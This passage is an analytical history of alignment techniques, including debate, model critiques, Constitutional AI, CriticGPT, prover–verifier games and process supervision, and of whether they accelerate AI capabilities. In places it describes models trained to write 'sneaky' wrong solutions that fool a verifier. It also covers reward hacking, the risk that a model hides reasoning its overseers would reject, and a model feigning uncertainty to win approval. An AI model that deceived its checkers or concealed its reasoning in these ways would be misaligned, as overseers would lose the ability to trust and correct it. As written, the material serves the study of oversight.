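Irving and colleagues worried about the opposite effect, that systems trained by debate might be weaker than others and developers would then be less likely to use them. A model might need extra capacity to play the debate game, beyond what it needs to know the answer. They gave some reasons for hope, including that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and noted that a model could strengthen its answers by simulating debates with itself. So they saw that debate might improve performance, and they counted this in its favour. Their long list of worries, from biased judges to security holes in the software, does not include speeding up AI.

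Debate has remained closer to theory than the simpler methods that followed. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) still studies how a debate between superintelligent debaters would go. Critiques, which amount to a debate with a single objection, were ready for practical use much earlier.

### Noticing a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to critique summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. This was the critique research that Cotra had recommended. The summaries answered a question about a passage, such as where a story takes place. Labellers found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they saw eight critiques from the model than when they saw none.

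Some labellers may have been accepting bad criticism. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

A rough calculation from these figures illustrates how the help could improve training. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a flaw of this kind, and the judge accepts every answer in which no flaw is found. Without help, the judge accepts all of the sound answers and 73% of the flawed ones, so sound answers make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73), or 58%, of the accepted answers. With help, the judge accepts only 55% of the flawed ones, and the sound share rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55), or 65%. A model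 trained on the accepted answers would then have better examples to learn from. Saunders and colleagues did not carry out that training, and they warned that their summaries were fairly easy to judge and that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

The researchers tested whether models could use critiques to improve their own answers. A large model wrote a summary, criticised it and rewrote it using the criticism, and the new version was usually better. Small models gained little or nothing. But the critique itself may not have caused the improvement. When the researchers had a model write several new versions without any critique and pick the best, the result was at least as good for a similar amount of computation.

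The study's most original measurement concerned flaws that a model can detect but leaves out of its critiques. The researchers chose between two of a model's answers in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the other used the model's written critiques, with a person judging how serious each one was. If the estimate picks better answers than the critiques do, the model has some information about flaws that its critiques leave out.

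Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but the reverse for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same size as models grew, so larger models' ability to point out flaws did not catch up with their ability to detect them.

The gap is bad for safety because a person can't act on a flaw that the model detects but doesn't describe. It matters much less to a company that only wants better answers, which can generate many and use the model's estimates of their quality to choose among them, without any explanation. The written critiques are the part of this research that helps human overseers, and a developer interested only in performance could leave them out.

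The paper presents better models as a purpose of the work. The researchers hoped to use critiques "for better training signal on difficult tasks", and suggested, as a next step, training a model on judgements made with the help of critiques to improve its summaries. They released tens of thousands of critiques, rewrites and ratings, and did not address in their discussion whether this might bring more capable systems sooner.

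### Judgements without people

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic went further and removed people from the half of the judging that concerned harm. *Constitutional AI* describes how the company trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. For this, people supplied only 16 written principles and some worked examples.

Anthropic started with a model it had trained only to be helpful. If asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model would typically give it. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using one of the principles and rewrite it to remove the harm. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 provocative prompts, more than three quarters of which were written by another model. They then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

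The next stage used AI feedback. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model chose the better one according to a principle, such as which answer a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. The researchers mixed these choices with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness and otherwise trained the model as in RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier assistant had often refused to discuss sensitive subjects.

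The critiques contributed less to this than the procedure's name suggests. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite worked nearly as well as asking for a critique first, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Anthropic kept them mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. The AI judge was more important. It chose better when it reasoned in writing first, but this also made it overconfident. It picked answers with near certainty, and the assistant trained on those verdicts began giving extreme replies. Limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

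AI feedback affects capabilities because it is faster to collect than human feedback. People take minutes to make a comparison, and a company that changes its goals has to collect new comparisons. A model can produce hundreds of thousands as soon as someone has written the instructions. Anthropic listed shorter development cycles among its reasons for the project. The procedure isn't restricted to harmlessness, and the researchers expected that AI feedback could also teach a model to be helpful and follow instructions, although this experiment still relied on human labellers for that.

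*Constitutional AI* warns of two side effects, misuse and hasty deployment. Methods that control a model's behaviour with less effort also make it easier to train a malicious model. Developers who no longer need human feedback might also release systems that people have hardly observed, with failures that nobody foresaw. The second warning resembles Critch's complaint that alignment work leads to earlier releases. The paper doesn't discuss whether needing less effort and human feedback would also speed up the development of more powerful models.

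### Finding bugs in ChatGPT's training data

OpenAI returned to critiques in 2024 with a task of obvious commercial value. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and could tell at once which ones had caught the bug because they had planted it themselves. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

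The human reviewers came from the workforce that rated answers for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program. The critic still caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. Reviewers who worked with it wrote fuller critiques than reviewers alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone.

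Another test used real training data for ChatGPT, most of it unrelated to programming. The researchers ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. But flagging suspicious answers is itself useful to a company cleaning a large set of training data.

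McAleese and colleagues explicitly distinguished oversight from capabilities research. They wrote that some researchers have models criticise themselves to get better final answers, while scalable oversight, their own field, tries to make human judges more accurate and does not aim to improve the underlying model.

That distinction is accurate only for the experiment itself. The paper gives the ultimate goal of such work as training "better and safer" models. It says the best test of a critic would be to train one coding model with assisted ratings and another with unassisted ratings, then compare their programs. OpenAI did not do this because it was too expensive. The researchers instead assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the model trained on their ratings will improve, though they noted that it might not, because a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own. If their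 assumption is correct, the critic makes ChatGPT better at programming, which is clearly a gain in capability.

By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about thirty times as much pretraining computation to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues saw a danger in this, since attackers with access to a program's source code could use a strong bug-finder to break into it, but they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to matter for that purpose. They raised no similar concern about the pace of AI development.

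### Answers that a weaker model can check

A different group on OpenAI's safety staff instead trained the model being judged to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each one was correct. The prover was told to be helpful in half of its attempts. In the rest it was told to be sneaky, which meant writing a wrong solution that would fool the verifier.

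The two models trained in alternate rounds. The verifier learned from a mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions, and the prover then learned to get higher rewards against the improved verifier. The reward had to rank every solution that fit the prover's role above every solution that didn't, and rank the more convincing solutions higher among those that fit. A simple rule that does this gives zero to a solution that doesn't fit the role, and 1 plus the verifier's score to one that does. Under this rule, a correct solution from the helpful prover would earn 1.9 if the verifier gave it 0.9 and 1.2 if the verifier gave it 0.2, while a wrong solution from the same prover would earn zero, however persuasive it was.

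Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, although the training used no human judgement. The researchers were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check.

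The helpful prover nevertheless scored lower than a prover trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a "legibility tax", which is a kind of alignment tax. This looks reassuring to anyone worried about capability externalities, because a developer who wants the highest score has a reason not to use the method.

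The training also produces a verifier, a small model that can tell right solutions from wrong ones even when a stronger model is trying to deceive it. A developer could discard the legible prover and keep the verifier, either to select the best of many solutions or to provide the reward for training another model. A reward model that resists deception is very useful because it makes reward hacking harder. But the experiment relied on problems with known answers, where a developer has little need of a verifier to provide the reward. The researchers left problems without an answer key to future work.

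### Why there were few warnings

Outsiders rarely objected that this research would speed up AI. From 2020 to 2023, Critch, Cotra, Hendrycks, Christiano, Habryka and their commenters argued mostly about preference learning and the products it made possible. The closest thing to a warning came in 2024, when Ren and colleagues described much of the research on supervising stronger models as capabilities research under another name. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing such work for years.

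The online discussion that used debate as its example was more about definitions than danger. The person who started it observed that if alignment means getting a system to do what its programmers intend, then a chess program that wins more often is better aligned, since its programmers want it to win. Someone replied that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it. Faster chips and better training algorithms make AI more useful without affecting its aims. A highly competent system might have no more compassion than a successful human sociopath, but it would still be very profitable as long as its owners could control it.

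According to the reply, it follows that safety researchers should avoid problems that companies will certainly solve themselves. That rule counts against work on the code critic, because every company that sells a programming assistant wants to find the bugs in its output. Work on the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured is easier to justify, because customers who will pay for correct answers have less reason to pay for a model that explains every possible error it detects.

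Others welcomed the overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated essay that cites work from 2024, tries to interest capabilities researchers in alignment by telling them it can improve performance and help launch products. Its list of suitable topics includes critiques, debate and process supervision. It credits Constitutional AI with making models safer, then asks what it would take for the same technique to improve the quality of their answers.

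Timing probably partly explains the shortage of warnings. By the end of 2022, there was a famous product built with RLHF but none built with critiques. The researchers also expected their methods to reduce performance, so speeding up AI capabilities seemed the less likely problem. Irving and colleagues feared such a reduction, and Kirchner and colleagues found one.

### Model graders and rubrics as rewards

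Reinforcement learning works well on mathematics, where a program can check the result, but by 2025 developers also wanted rewards for tasks that no program can check, such as writing a medical explanation or a business plan. In August 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had been developing a "universal verifier", a model that would grade answers in such fields as well during reinforcement learning. Press accounts connected this unpublished work with the prover–verifier research. OpenAI's published experiment used school mathematics, and it does not show that the method works without known answers or that any product depends on it.

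OpenAI openly documents a simpler version in its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train OpenAI's models further. The customer writes instructions for judging an answer, a model uses them to assign a score, and the score becomes the reward.

A rubric breaks such a judgement into parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI gave each question its own checklist, and a model decided which items an answer satisfied. One of their ways of turning the checklist into a reward was:

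reward = total weight of the items satisfied / total weight of all items

Suppose a checklist for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to naming the likely illness, 3 to mentioning a dangerous alternative and 2 to advising a follow-up visit. An answer that misses only the dangerous alternative earns (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

This is close to Anthropic's 2022 procedure, in which a model also judged answers by written standards and its judgments became the reward. The main difference is that Anthropic's principles were general and concerned harm, while a rubric of this kind lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Training on it therefore rewards knowledge and sound reasoning directly.

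The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the idea to train a released model, Kimi K2. According to its 2025 technical report, the model compared its own answers against rubrics for qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, and learned from the results. Moonshot also kept training the model's judgement on tasks with checkable answers, so that its grading would improve along with its writing. This doesn't prove that developers needed the safety papers to think of model graders, because a company with a capable model and tasks without checkable answers has an obvious reason to use the model as a grader.

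## Process supervision: a safety method published as a capability gain

In 2022 safety researchers recommended process supervision, which means grading each step of an AI system's work, as a way to keep systems understandable while they took on longer and harder tasks. In May 2023 OpenAI credited the method with a record score in mathematics in the first sentence of its announcement.

### The safety case in 2022

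In April 2022, Ought, a machine-learning laboratory building a research assistant called Elicit, set out the argument for process supervision in the post *Supervise process, not outcomes* (Ought, 2022). Developers of an outcome-based system adjust all its parts together until the final results score well. Developers of a process-based system break the task into steps that people understand and supervise those steps directly. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

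Ought's safety argument was that measures of results can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. If a clever system can raise its score more easily by interfering with sensors or corrupting institutions, training will eventually teach it to do so. An AI business adviser trained on profits, for example, learns whatever raises profits. Training it on a supervisor's judgement of each proposal, made before anyone acts on it, does less to encourage tricks that only work once the proposal is carried out.

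Ought listed a gain in capabilities as the first benefit of its approach, ahead of alignment. Ordinary training favoured tasks with quick feedback, and Ought's examples included persuading people in short conversations and developing toxic molecules. Ought wanted AI to help with tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting over decades, setting policy and doing alignment research, and it called this shift "better differential capabilities". When people asked whether it was working on such capabilities or on alignment, Ought answered that the two were fundamentally tied together.

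Ought also sought impressive results from process feedback because they might shift researchers' tastes and skills towards it. It expected strong pressure towards outcome-based training, which can almost always improve a system on any single measure, and it thought DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped for that kind of training. In the comments on Ought's post, one reader doubted that a shift to process feedback would last, because anyone running a real system would face strong pressure to train the whole system on the final measure. Another replied that the same people would worry about how the system behaved in unfamiliar conditions.

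Tamera Lanham, then in a training programme for alignment researchers, published a related proposal on 3 August 2022. It built on a finding from capabilities research that language models solved more logic and mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. Lanham suggested that people or automated tools could read this reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking, an approach she called externalized reasoning oversight.

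Her plan works only if the written reasoning actually produces the answer. Researchers would need tests for this, and perhaps models that depend more on what they write. One of her ideas was to build models with fewer layers, which could do less thinking between written words. She wanted these models to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones, and hoped that longer written reasoning would make up for any loss in performance. She also warned that training a model to produce reasoning people approve of could teach it to hide reasoning they wouldn't approve of. This worry grew once companies began training models to reason at length.

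Lanham treated the performance gain as something other researchers had already achieved and safety researchers could now use. One commenter thought the plan would still put developers at a disadvantage, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. The commenter made an exception for mathematical proofs and programming, where people can trust a result without knowing how somebody thought of it, and OpenAI's experiment the following year was in mathematics.

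### Verifiers and DeepMind's comparison

OpenAI's work on school mathematics began as an attempt to raise scores. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems, and showed that even large versions of GPT-3 did poorly on them. A naive extrapolation suggested that a model fine-tuned in the usual way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had.

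The researchers trained a verifier instead. For each training problem, a model wrote 100 solutions, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier learned to predict these marks. On a new problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions, and they kept the one the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Performance began to fall beyond about 400 generated solutions per problem, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. So researchers already had a practical reason, apart from safety, to want a verifier that assessed reasoning better.

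DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), using the same school problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. The team included Jonathan Uesato, who had advised Ought on its post, and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate. They counted wrong final answers and used human judgments to measure how often solutions with the right answer contained mistakes in reasoning. These mistakes mattered to the team for safety because checking only the answer doesn't reveal them.

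In each experiment below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers then took either the most common answer or the answer that a reward model favoured. The outcome reward model was trained on final answers, and the process reward model was trained on people's judgements of individual steps.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
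|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
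| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

A developer who only wanted right answers had little reason to collect process feedback. Training on final answers needed between one and four tokens of human supervision per question, while imitation needed hundreds, and the two led to similar numbers of wrong answers. They differed more in their reasoning. For example, one model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses every two days.

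The outcome reward model spotted flawed reasoning better than its training would suggest. Its predictions matched people's judgements of steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting greater satisfaction.

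The DeepMind paper studied safety but also claimed a performance gain. Its best system, trained with reinforcement learning, cut wrong answers to 12.7%, from the previous best of 16.8%. Process feedback had roughly no alignment tax when measured by right answers, but a clear one when the cost of labels is included.

People outside safety research were also starting to grade steps. Earlier in 2022, Li and colleagues' *On the advance of making language models better reasoners* had introduced a verifier that checked the intermediate numbers in a solution by matching text. When Uesato and colleagues tried that approach, 15.9% of answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% using human judgements of steps. Developers interested only in performance would therefore probably have started grading steps without Ought or DeepMind's safety researchers, though perhaps not with human graders.

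### How OpenAI collected its labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* combined the two lines of work. Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman, who had all worked on the verifiers, co-wrote it with Jan Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI. Instead of school problems, the paper used MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that Dan Hendrycks had helped create.

The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF. The researchers first gave their models extra training on mathematical text. For the large models, this included about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data", which suggests that the mathematics project drew on the company's research into critiques. The researchers also taught the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, to put each step on its own line.

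Labellers then read the solutions one step at a time. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but added little, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one way of solving the problem. In the main phase, a labeller stopped at the first negative step. Applicants had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. OpenAI hired many doctoral students in mathematics and physics, who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job with slightly better pay.

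Stopping at the first mistake kept the comparison with outcome supervision fairly simple. For a correct solution, both methods show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where it is. Stopping there also limited the labeling work, because without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

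To avoid spending this expensive labour on obvious errors, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had the wrong final answer but a high score from their best reward model so far. A high score on such a solution means the reward model has misjudged at least one step, so the labels correct a mistake it is actually making. They retrained it on the new labels and repeated the process ten times. In smaller experiments, they estimated that choosing solutions this way, called active learning, made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. If the same ratio held for the full project, which they couldn't afford to test, random selection would have required about two million labels to match the 800,000 they used.

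Those 800,000 labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI published the whole set under the name PRM800K.

### From step scores to a chosen solution

The process reward model learned to predict the label for each step. To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied its estimates that the individual steps were acceptable:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here n is the number of steps and pᵢ is the estimated probability that step i is correct. The product is meant to be the probability that the whole solution is correct.

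One of the problems that labellers saw involves a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x. The task is to find x. Suppose two solutions both begin with x / (3x − 7) = 2/5, but one makes an error when multiplying out. With invented probabilities, the scores could be:

| Step | Solution A | Estimate | Solution B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
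| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.20 |
| 3 | x = 14 | 0.97 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.90 | | 0.18 |

The last step of solution B follows from the one before it, so it can get a high estimate. The product is still low because one bad step spoils the solution. An average would penalize the bad step less and give B 0.69.

Multiplying the step estimates slightly favours short solutions. Three steps with an estimate of 0.98 each give a score of 0.94, but twenty such steps give only 0.67. The researchers also tried using the lowest estimate as the score and counting neutral steps as bad. The choice hardly mattered, since all four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems.

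For the main test they had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and took the solution with the highest score. The process reward model chose a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. Hunter Lightman, a lead researcher on the project, gave the figures for the alternatives in a talk that July. According to Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, an outcome reward model reached 72.4%, and taking GPT-4's most common answer reached 69.6%. The team also tried about 230 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which came out after OpenAI had compiled the model's pretraining data:

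| Method of choosing | MATH problems solved | Out of 500 | Recent exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 391 | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 362 | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 348 | 61.3% |

The advantage of process supervision grew with the number of solutions searched. Searching a larger pool helps most on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. The generator solved one trigonometry problem only 0.1% of the time, or about two solutions in 1,860, and the process reward model picked a correct one. Unlike the process reward model, the outcome reward model got slightly worse on the easiest problems as the pool grew, because it sometimes gave a wrong solution the highest score.

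This main comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many, while the process model was trained on solutions chosen to be difficult. To correct this, the researchers trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to label them instead of people. This AI feedback let them run experiments that would have cost too much with human labellers. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision with every amount of data they tried.

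The smaller experiments also helped explain the advantage. Part of it came from solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. When the large reward model marked these down, outcome supervision improved noticeably but still trailed process supervision, so knowing where a solution goes wrong must help too. Most attempts at a hard problem contain some error, so a model learns little from a label that doesn't show where the error is.

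### Was the alignment tax negative?

OpenAI's researchers described this gain in accuracy as a negative alignment tax. They welcomed it because it could make developers more willing to adopt the method, and they expected wider use to have "positive alignment side-effects". OpenAI's announcement of 31 May 2023, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, added that the tax was negative "at least in the math domain" and expressed hope that the method would prove both safer and more capable in other fields too.

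The researchers embraced the capability gain as a reason for optimism about alignment. Their discussion of its effects on alignment did not consider whether widespread adoption of process supervision would also bring more powerful systems sooner.

OpenAI's paper gives good evidence that process supervision improves performance, but it does not measure safety. A program checked the chosen solutions only by their final answers. DeepMind's team had counted right answers reached through flawed reasoning, a closer measure of what process supervision is supposed to prevent. For safety, OpenAI relied on its argument that the method rewards reasoning people endorse.

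The experiment also left the generator unchanged. The process reward model selected among GPT-4's solutions, but no model learned to reason in a way that people approved of. The researchers called reinforcement learning on the generator a natural next step and said they had intentionally left it out. Such training would have tested the safety claim more directly. For example, it might have shown whether a model rewarded by the step grader learned to write steps that only looked sound.

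Whether the alignment tax was negative also depends on whether one counts the expense of the work, as Leike's own list of alignment taxes did. Outcome labels for MATH cost almost nothing, because a program can compare answers, while process labels required a large team of well-educated people. A company with a fixed budget might have done better to spend the money on something else, such as more computing power, but the paper didn't make that comparison.

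OpenAI attributed the difference from DeepMind's result to the number of labels. A small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, as DeepMind had found, and process supervision did better when the researchers collected more of it. They also used a stronger model and harder problems. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the smaller experiments support it. It implies that developers got the negative tax only after paying for many labels.

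### Lightman's talk

Lightman's talk, which OpenAI posted on 21 July 2023, is better evidence of the team's motives than the paper's discussion of alignment. He said his group, MathGen, worked on making large language models better at hard reasoning problems. Its central questions included whether models could do more than match patterns, and whether anyone could hope to build one that solved open problems. He described the field's history as a series of rising scores, from GPT-3's struggles with school problems to GPT-4.

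He also said the team had noticed that RLHF was a powerful way to get language models to behave as people wanted, and that GPT-4 seemed to have more mathematical knowledge than its answers showed. So they wondered whether human feedback on each step could draw this knowledge out. Four months before the paper's release, Christiano had written that RLHF did not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. By then some of his former colleagues were already using human feedback to improve reasoning.

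Lightman raised alignment near the end of the talk, as his last point about the project before he turned to future work. He said that process supervision might be an example of a negative alignment tax. He thought it could become a powerful way to align more capable systems if it also worked outside mathematics. This order suggests that a group trying to improve reasoning had found a method that also had a safety argument, and not that a safety group had discovered a capability by accident. It doesn't prove that he thought safety unimportant, since many in his audience had come for the mathematics.

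Lightman's open questions included how to use the step labels to train models that write better solutions in the first place. His team had shown that a model like GPT-4 could learn to point out wrong steps, yet GPT-4 still wrote them. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting and describing flaws and had treated it as a problem for oversight, whereas Lightman saw an opportunity to produce models that reason better. The paper did not include this training, but he gave no sign that his group considered it too dangerous to pursue.

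A listener asked whether machine-made data could replace the expensive human labels. Lightman said his group was exploring this, and mentioned Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* as an example of a model judging its own work. The approach had not yet clearly succeeded for mathematics, since an untrained model would often call a step correct even when it contained an obvious error. By Lightman's account, then, a method Anthropic had developed to make its assistant harmless was already inspiring work to make OpenAI's models better at reasoning.

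Another listener wanted models to write proofs. Lightman answered that process supervision suited proofs well, because it does not need a final answer to check, but that qualified labellers would be hard to find. To grade problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, they would have to be able to solve them. Ought had raised this difficulty more generally when it wrote about tasks where nobody can look up the result.

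### A capability result under a safety label

Some LessWrong readers doubted that the announcement had much to do with safety. One asked what alignment could mean for a system that solves mathematics problems, and what an unaligned chain of thought would look like. This reader also wondered how much "alignment washing" was going on, but acknowledged having read only an excerpt. Another found some of the arguments for a negative alignment tax compelling, but pointed out that the experiments were about drawing out capabilities and were connected to safety only by analogy.

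That second criticism accurately describes the measurements, but an unaligned chain of thought does have a meaning here. A model produces one when it reaches the right number by bad reasoning, and DeepMind's face-mask example shows how outcome training can reward this. Similarly, a future system might reach results people like through steps they would reject if they saw them. Mathematics is a weak test of this because bad steps seldom lead to correct answers there, as Uesato and colleagues had said six months earlier.

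A third reader sarcastically claimed to be shocked that better training data, which took more human effort to make, had given a better result. The smaller experiments partly address this objection, since they compared the methods on the same solutions and showed how much the additional information helped. But the reader was right that the comparison did not hold human effort constant when an answer key was available.

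Under the rule that Hendrycks and Woodside had proposed the year before, the result clearly counted as a capability gain. Their list of general capabilities included reasoning, and OpenAI reported a large improvement on a standard reasoning test that Hendrycks had helped to build. The paper's acknowledgements thank him for feedback. Applying Christiano's formula would instead require knowing how much safety progress came with the gain, and the paper offers an argument about that but no measurement.

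### Byrnes on more powerful systems

In 2023 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that process supervision would carry a very large alignment tax once AI systems became powerful enough to transform society. He was discussing a version he attributed to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, in which a system thinks for a while without access to the outside world, then proposes an action, such as sending an email. Occasionally a person judges a proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses that judgement to change only the thinking that led to the proposal.

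Because the system is never rewarded for the results of its actions, training can't gradually teach it to acquire money or influence without anyone noticing. Byrnes agreed that the plan would prevent this failure, but thought it did little about a system that had picked up dangerous long-term goals in some other way and was waiting for a chance to act on them.

His argument about the tax began with the reviewer, who hasn't followed the project and so may struggle to judge a single step. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be a very good question, but the reviewer cannot tell it from thousands of similar questions that would waste time. To grade the step properly, the reviewer might have to redo a large part of the work.

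A related problem affects proposals to gather information. If the system proposes spending $225 on a laser-safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit, the reviewer needs to know whether it really is unsure. It may already be able to calculate the limit and have learned that such requests get good marks. Byrnes also expected this kind of training to rule out good actions whose reasons people can't follow. His example was a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no one would have played if they chose only moves that made sense to a reviewer.

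This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. Byrnes allowed that the tax might be zero or negative for existing systems, which weren't very good at figuring things out. A step in a competition problem also needs little context to judge. He based his argument on the expectation that powerful AI would work more like a planning system that learns by trial and error than like a language model, and he warned that the argument might not apply to other designs. He also wasn't criticising the version that Ought had proposed, which would leave less room for hidden thinking between steps.

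If Byrnes was right, OpenAI's reason for welcoming the negative tax has a serious weakness. Developers who adopt process supervision because it raises scores would have the same reason to drop it when outcome training does better. They would gain stronger models in the meantime, and the safety benefit would disappear just as the systems became dangerous. Ought's partial answer was that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided someone had already worked out how to do it. That would justify developing the method early, but it relies on the trouble being visible in time.

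### The missing warnings and the fate of the labels

None of these critics asked OpenAI to withhold the result or the labels, and no dated warning against publishing either has come to light. That is surprising after two years of argument about RLHF. The readers who saw a capability result presented as safety work complained that this was misleading, not that the result would speed up AI.

Ought came closest to predicting the gain. It wrote in 2022 that process supervision would make AI more capable at some tasks, though it expected the benefit in tasks where nobody can check the results, and OpenAI found it in a subject with known answers. Ought had also hoped that a striking success would draw researchers away from training on outcomes.

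OpenAI gave two reasons for the release. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, removing the cost of collecting labels would encourage research on aligning language models. Lightman told his audience he hoped the release would encourage research on building powerful process reward models. In 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* treated the method as a way to raise performance, and the difficulty of getting step labels as the main obstacle.

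Much of the later research stopped using human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this to methods such as Math-Shepherd, which other researchers published in 2023. To grade a step, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a model finish it several times. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the step might get a grade of 0.75. If the grade drops to 0.1 at the next step, that step probably contains the mistake.

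Grades of this kind still show where a solution goes wrong, which had helped performance, but they do not reflect human approval of the reasoning, on which Ought and OpenAI had based the case for safety. Because the method judges each step by outcomes, a step that no person would endorse gets a high grade as long as it tends to lead to right answers. Researchers who only wanted models to be better at mathematics could therefore grade steps without the human approval that had made process supervision a safety proposal.

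Process reward models have proved less dependable than the first results suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing ones typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models asked to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, so a model in training can exploit its mistakes, and prefers checks that a program can carry out exactly. *LeanPRM* gets its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, whereas OpenAI had hired doctoral students to label steps.

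## What the laboratories said about safety work that raises capabilities

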